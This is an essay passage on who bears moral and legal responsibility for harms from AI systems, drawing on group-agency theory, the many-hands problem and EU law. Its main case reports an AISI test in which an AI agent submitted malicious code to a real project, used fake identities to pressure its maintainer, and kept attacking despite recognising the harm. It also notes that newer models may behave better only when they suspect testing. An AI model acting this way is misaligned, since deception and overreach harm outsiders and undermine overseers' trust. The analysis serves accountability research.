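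A defender of closure could accept all this about bacteria and babies and hold only that closure is necessary for responsibility. If only a closed system can be an agent, and only an agent can be responsible, then a company that isn't closed can't be responsible, and blaming it is shorthand for blaming people. But a chemical company that poisons a river may count as closed or not depending on whether its customers' payments maintain its workforce directly or through several steps. It would be strange if its guilt depended on that too.

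Responsibility here means being a fair target for blame. It also differs from accountability, the duty to explain one's conduct to people who may judge it, and from liability, the duty to pay. In many countries a dog's owner has to pay if it bites someone, even if she took every precaution and nobody blames her.

### When a group can be to blame

List and Pettit set out three conditions for responsibility in *Group Agency* and apply them to organizations as well as people:

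1. The agent faces a morally significant choice, one in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options.
3. It has the control it needs to choose between them.

Control looks like the hardest condition for an organization to meet, since individual people carry out everything it does. List and Pettit answer with the example of water boiling in a sealed flask. One molecule breaks the flask by striking a weak point, but if it had missed, another would have hit it, so the boiling explains the break better than the molecule does. A lab that decides to release a model controls the release in the same way, because if the engineer who publishes it were ill, a colleague would do it. The engineer is responsible too, because she still chose to take part.

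A lab can meet all the conditions for responsibility. Suppose its tests show that a new model sometimes recommends dangerous doses of a medicine. The board has to choose between releasing the model and delaying it, has a report that describes the danger, and can order the delay. A lab that skips the tests to avoid blame can still be responsible, because the decision not to test is also a significant choice that it can judge and control.

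An AI collective may face significant choices as well. Its agents might have to decide whether to install an update that repairs a fault but exposes customers' records. Current models can usually explain why installing it would be wrong. The collective's control depends on whether judging an action wrong affects what it does. The staff's power to overrule the agents doesn't show that the collective lacks control, since employers can overrule employees too. List thinks AI systems might one day qualify as responsible agents. In his 2021 paper he suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody has accepted liability.

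A market fails the test for responsibility. Suppose a flattering chatbot drives a more accurate one out of business. Each customer chose a chatbot and each investor chose some shares, but nobody chose between a world with the accurate chatbot and a world without it. Prices combine these decisions, but a market has no procedure for considering the combined result and rejecting it. The sociotechnical whole includes markets and users, so it fails for the same reason, even if it is closed and the lab inside it passes.

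List and Pettit do allow blaming a group that is not yet quite able to bear responsibility. Parents hold children responsible partly so that they will become responsible, and a public that blames a loose group may push its members to organize. That could make sense for a handful of labs, which could set up a body with the power to bind them all, but it is hard to see how it could work for millions of users and shareholders.

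### Blaming the model

Calling AI systems agents could let companies shift blame onto them. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, not a property inside a system, and that whoever receives it can then be called on to answer for what happens. If so, a claim that AI is becoming "more agentic" doesn't measure anything, and in practice it may move accountability from a company to its model.

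Part of the evidence comes from social science. The anthropologist Laura Ahearn wrote in 2001 that agency is not a quantity that a person can have more or less of. The sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers should study when people start to treat an AI system as an agent, which Anicker's group calls the social licensing of agency. In one of Anicker's studies, only some of the people who talked with a chatbot found it agent-like. An older warning about blame comes from the sociologist Monica Casper, who argued in 1994 that attributing agency to things that are not human can deflect attention from the people who hold power. Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber made a similar case about autonomous weapons in 2016.

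The remaining evidence comes from AI research, where Timaite and Castelle checked influential definitions of an agent for two groups of features. Flexibility covers controlling one's behavior, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to. All six of the 1990s definitions they compare include control and design, but only the one by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studied multi-agent systems, includes any form of accountability. The five that leave it out include one close to the closure tradition, by the roboticist Tim Smithers, who drew on Varela and required an agent to cope with the consequences of its actions while remaining viable.

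Timaite and Castelle show that companies have an incentive to shift blame, not that they do it. At least one company has clearly tried. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares, and he sued. The British Columbia tribunal that decided the case in 2024 said the airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

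The tribunal didn't need to decide whether the chatbot was an agent, because a company can be responsible for what its agents do, as it is for what its employees do. Calling a chatbot an agent is therefore less likely to let a company escape blame, at least where courts examine the claim. Timaite and Castelle's own theory gives a less secure defense against such blame-shifting. If agency is only what people attribute, people could come to attribute it to chatbots, and nothing in the theory would make that a mistake. To say that a company is wrongly shifting blame, one needs a fact about the company that stays true however people talk, such as its power to change the chatbot.

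### Blaming everyone

The view that only the whole is closed raises the opposite worry. If the agent is the lab together with its staff, suppliers, users and investors, so many parties contribute to a harm that each can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996.

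When fault is spread across many people, courts as well as the public can fail to hold anyone responsible. In 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the judge stopped the case because the law at the time required a senior person to be guilty before the company could be, and the evidence didn't point to one. Pettit uses the case to argue that it should be possible to hold the company itself responsible. That remedy works for a ferry company because it has a board, but a whole that includes the passengers and the port has none.

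Learning machines add a different problem. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people can fairly be blamed for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine either, so for some harms nobody is responsible. This gap would exist even if one person built and operated the machine alone.

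Several philosophers have since argued that the gap is smaller than it looks. Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) accepts that automated cars and weapons have a kind of agency, but says they exercise it in partnerships that people supervise, so those people are responsible as managers are for their staff. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes gaps in blame, private explanation, public explanation and the duty to prevent harm, and holds that each needs its own remedy.

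Another, simpler reply to Matthias is that labs know in broad terms that a model may deceive people or break rules, because they test for this, even though they can't foresee each thing it will do. Similarly, someone who lets a tiger out of its cage can predict that it may attack someone, though not whom. Matthias's argument therefore succeeds only for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect, and each published incident makes that set smaller.

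### Following control

One way to avoid both worries is to map who depends on whom. People who keep a system going can often also do that work differently or stop doing it. Engineers can retrain a model, operators can cut off its tools, and large funders can attach conditions to their money. On this view, each party is responsible for what it could have changed without unreasonable sacrifice, given what it knew or should have found out. Responsibility can then be assigned without finding a single agent to blame for everything.

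The map needs two corrections before it can be used to assign responsibility. First, some parties help maintain a system without controlling it. A power company keeps a chatbot running but can't influence what it tells a patient, except by cutting power to the data center. Second, a party can have control even if it does no maintenance. The US government did nothing to maintain Anthropic's models in June 2026 but could still order their withdrawal. Closure leaves out links that only restrict or stop a system, though these are among the most important for responsibility.

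Unlike responsibility, closure also requires a return link. If a sponsor who pays regardless of results replaces the customers in the invented company, the closed set shrinks to the model and its software. But the engineers still train the model, choose its safeguards and can switch it off, so their responsibility for what it does can't have changed, even though they are now outside the closed set.

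Investors can be part of the closed set without controlling anything. A teacher whose pension fund owns a few hundred dollars of a cloud company's shares can't change how a model behaves, and may not know that she owns them. If the financial system comes to depend on AI and so joins the loop, she doesn't become responsible for the model's mistakes. But suppose an investor with a seat on a lab's board makes its next billion dollars conditional on a release by December, although the staff have told him that the safety tests will run until March. He shares the blame for whatever the unfinished tests would have found.

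Ordinary users control their own use. Someone who gives an agent access to her employer's customer database and tells it to do whatever it takes is responsible for a foreseeable part of the result. Someone who pays $20 a month for help with her letters has no influence on how the lab trains its models. A million subscribers together do have influence, as those who objected to the removal of GPT-4o found, but they have no procedure for using it.

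Some people will find this too lenient on users, since their money funds the next model. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young takes a more moderate position on people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. She thinks buyers are not to blame for factory conditions but share a duty to join with others to change them, and that the duty is greater for people with more power, more to gain and a greater ability to organize. Applied to AI, her view gives users a duty to act, for example by supporting rules for labs, without reducing the blame on whoever approved a bad release.

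### The July 2026 test

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models, is a good case because two organizations were involved and both have published detailed accounts. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, in which an agent has to find a target such as a protected file in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

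In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic, stopped the runs still in progress within about an hour, and has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

AISI put part of the blame on its own choices. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed their training made that unnecessary. It did not monitor the runs as they happened. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". But AISI also reports that in other runs the agent acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to succeed as intended,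 so the error can't be the whole explanation.

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not seen it deceive real people in this way before. Anthropic judged the overreach somewhat less severe than in another recent incident, because the model had tried permitted methods first and the faulty instructions made those unlikely to work. It also pointed out that the safeguards on its generally available model would have flagged the behavior at once if they had been on.

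Both organizations then replayed the run in simulation, and the results bear on whether the model could be to blame. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from early points, but in only 13 percent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Later in the attack, the model stopped by itself in 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic hypothesizes that a kind of "momentum" builds up, in which the model's notes and past actions imply that its course has approval (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*).

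In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) started from the moment before the model submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to its notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. It attacked anyway in every sample. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be motivated reasoning, meaning that the model finds bad reasons to conclude that its actions are acceptable.

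The accounts differ more on what has happened since. Anthropic found that its newer models began the attack in at most 13 percent of replays. AISI cautions that those models also state more often that someone may be testing them, so they may behave better only when they suspect a test.

The table lists who could have changed what happened.

| Who | What they could have changed | What they had reason to expect |
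|---|---|---|
| AISI | Internet access, instructions, monitoring, when to stop | That agents look for unintended routes, though not deception on this scale |
| Anthropic | The model's training, and its terms for tests without filters | That a skilled hacking model might exceed its task |
| The maintainer | Whether the project accepted the code | Nothing, since nobody had told him or her about the test |
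| Anthropic's customers and investors | Almost nothing in these runs | Nothing about this test |

AISI bears most of the responsibility for exposing outsiders to the model, and Anthropic for what the model was disposed to do. Control alone does not make someone mainly responsible. The maintainer had the final say over the code, but if the deception had worked, hardly anyone would have put the main blame on the person it deceived. This division of responsibility fits a principle AISI (2026) stated in October, that a test environment has to prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". That principle puts the duty on the organization that controls the environment.

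Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which Anthropic had reported on July 30, in which Claude models reached the internet, and then real computer systems, because of an outside tester's configuration mistake. AISI, by contrast, had opened the connection on purpose. A tester who makes a mistake may be careless, but one who knowingly puts strangers at risk owes them a justification. AISI's justification is that the practice was common and had seemed safe with weaker models, which explains the decision but also shows that AISI needed to review it.

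If only the whole is closed, the individual involved in the event is Anthropic with its staff, suppliers and customers, and Mythos 5 is one of its parts. AISI is outside the whole because the UK government funds it and Anthropic would survive without it. Blaming the whole would therefore include subscribers who had never heard of the test and leave out AISI, which connected the model to the internet. We would still have to ask who had control, both inside and outside the whole.

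If not even the whole is closed, and responsibility requires closure, one can blame only living people. Some of them made identifiable choices, such as writing the faulty instructions. But no particular person failed to revisit AISI's policy on internet access, a standing practice that the institute as a body should have reviewed. Blaming only individuals therefore raises the problem of many hands again. Someone who denies that companies are closed can avoid this problem by holding AISI and Anthropic responsible, as List and Pettit would, but must then accept that responsibility doesn't require closure.

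There is a little support for the view that AI collectives can be closed. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. But the agents didn't maintain one another's software or models, and AISI's staff set up every run, so they didn't form a closed unit without people. Even if they had, AISI's share of the responsibility would be the same, just as a guard who leaves a prison gate open is responsible for doing so even though the prisoners make their own choices.

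Those who think closure is the wrong test can say that Mythos 5 was itself an agent, since it pursued a goal and changed its plan when the maintainer refused. Whether it was also responsible depends on List and Pettit's conditions. Its choice was plainly significant, and in replays it could often judge that the attack would harm a real person. It is harder to show that it had control, because its judgment made a large difference early in the run but almost none later, when an explicit order worked much better than evidence of harm.

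People also continue with plans they would condemn if asked, and we blame them partly because they can take the blame to heart and act differently next time. A model whose run has ended can't, and any change in its successors comes from Anthropic's training. Perhaps the model deserves some blame in a limited sense, but this doesn't reduce the responsibility of the two organizations, which are the only ones that can do anything about it.

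### What EU law asks

The Record reported in August that a series of such incidents had raised questions about liability. EU law is the most developed attempt to divide duties among the makers and users of AI, though it didn't govern AISI's test, which took place in Britain.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties mainly to two roles. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must manage risks and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions,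 assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Under these definitions, in a case like the July test, Anthropic would be the provider and AISI the deployer, though a hacking exercise probably isn't a high-risk use. Someone who writes letters with a chatbot at home is neither. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's duties.

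The Act doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation, but the new Product Liability Directive does. The directive has been in force since December 2024. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone claiming compensation for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data caused by a defect doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU.

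Several of the directive's liability rules depend on control. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, but not if the defect comes from a software update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within its control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer itself.

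Suppose a company in the EU sells an agent that breaks into an open-source project, and the break-in destroys the private files of 1,000 people, who lose €500 each. If the agent and a component inside it were both defective, a victim could claim her full €500 from either manufacturer, because the directive makes them jointly liable, and the two could then settle their shares between themselves. This is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, because her claim doesn't depend on working out who contributed what. The volunteers who run the project would not have to pay under the directive, which excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

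A test with the filters off is harder to classify. Under the directive, a manufacturer controls any modification it authorizes, so a developer that agrees to remove its filters might remain liable. But the developer could reply that it supplied that version only to expert testers, who had no reason to expect it to be as safe as an ordinary product. The directive leaves the testers' own carelessness to national law.

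Neither law makes a company's duties depend on whether money or upkeep flows back to it from its users. The AI Act's definition of a provider applies "whether for payment or free of charge". A lab funded by subscriptions and one funded by a foundation's grant therefore have the same duties for the same model, even if only the first forms a closed system with its customers.
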